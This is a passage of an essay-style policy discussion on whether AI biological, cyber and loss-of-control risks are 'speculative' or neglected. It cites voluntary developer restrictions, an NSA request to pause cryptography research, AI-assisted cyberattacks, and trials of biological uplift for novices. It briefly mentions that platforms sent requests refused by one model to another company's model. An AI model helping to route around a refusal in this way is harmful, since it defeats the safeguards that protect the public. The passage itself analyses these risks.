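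In the United States, much of that gap remains. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, pointed out that Anthropic blocked the suspicious biological research voluntarily and that no law required it to. One developer's caution is not enough when platforms can send refused requests to another company's model, as one did.

Cryptography is an even better example. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026) relayed a story that the National Security Agency wanted the companies to pause and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Although the agency specializes in codes, it had to ask the companies to pause. Their statement announced new restrictions but no pause.

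This reply is less complete than it was in 2023, since the EU, California and other governments have adopted rules for frontier developers. It also claims only that public authority over the models is neglected, not that biological and cyber threats are neglected in general. More grants can pay for tests and draft bills, but only a legislature can create that authority, so the defence still has to address competition for lawmakers' time.

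The argument from concreteness applies best to cyber misuse, which has the best evidence of harm but also the largest existing defences. The argument from neglect applies best to loss of control, which had the fewest existing institutions but has the most speculative path to catastrophe. The safety side can make a good argument for each risk, but it cannot use evidence of cybercrime to prove that humans may lose control of AI, or the shortage of alignment researchers to prove that cybersecurity is neglected.

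### How the label "speculative" has fared

Cyber misuse had stopped being speculative by November 2025 at the latest. By then, organisations had lost data to attackers who relied heavily on AI, and the cases of 2026 involved far more victims. An AI-assisted cyberattack with casualties or damage on a catastrophic scale is still speculative. Critics can fairly insist on that distinction, but they can no longer group AI-assisted hacking with distant scenarios about superintelligence.

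The label "speculative" has remained accurate longer for biological misuse than for cyber misuse. Raji and the anonymous researchers were broadly right about the models of 2023, and even the models of mid-2025 gave novices no clear advantage in completing the laboratory sequence. Those who also dismissed future models had a weaker case. Models have since outscored specialists on difficult questions and stopped making several of the mistakes that held novices back in 2025. Trained scientists have also made some effort to use them covertly.

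None of this shows that a novice could now use AI to carry out a mass-casualty biological attack. "Unproven" is a fairer word than "speculative" for that risk, because researchers can now test the most important step by repeating Active Site's trial with current models and more people. If the new trial clearly found no uplift, sceptics would have much better evidence than they had in 2023, while a large effect would greatly weaken their case.
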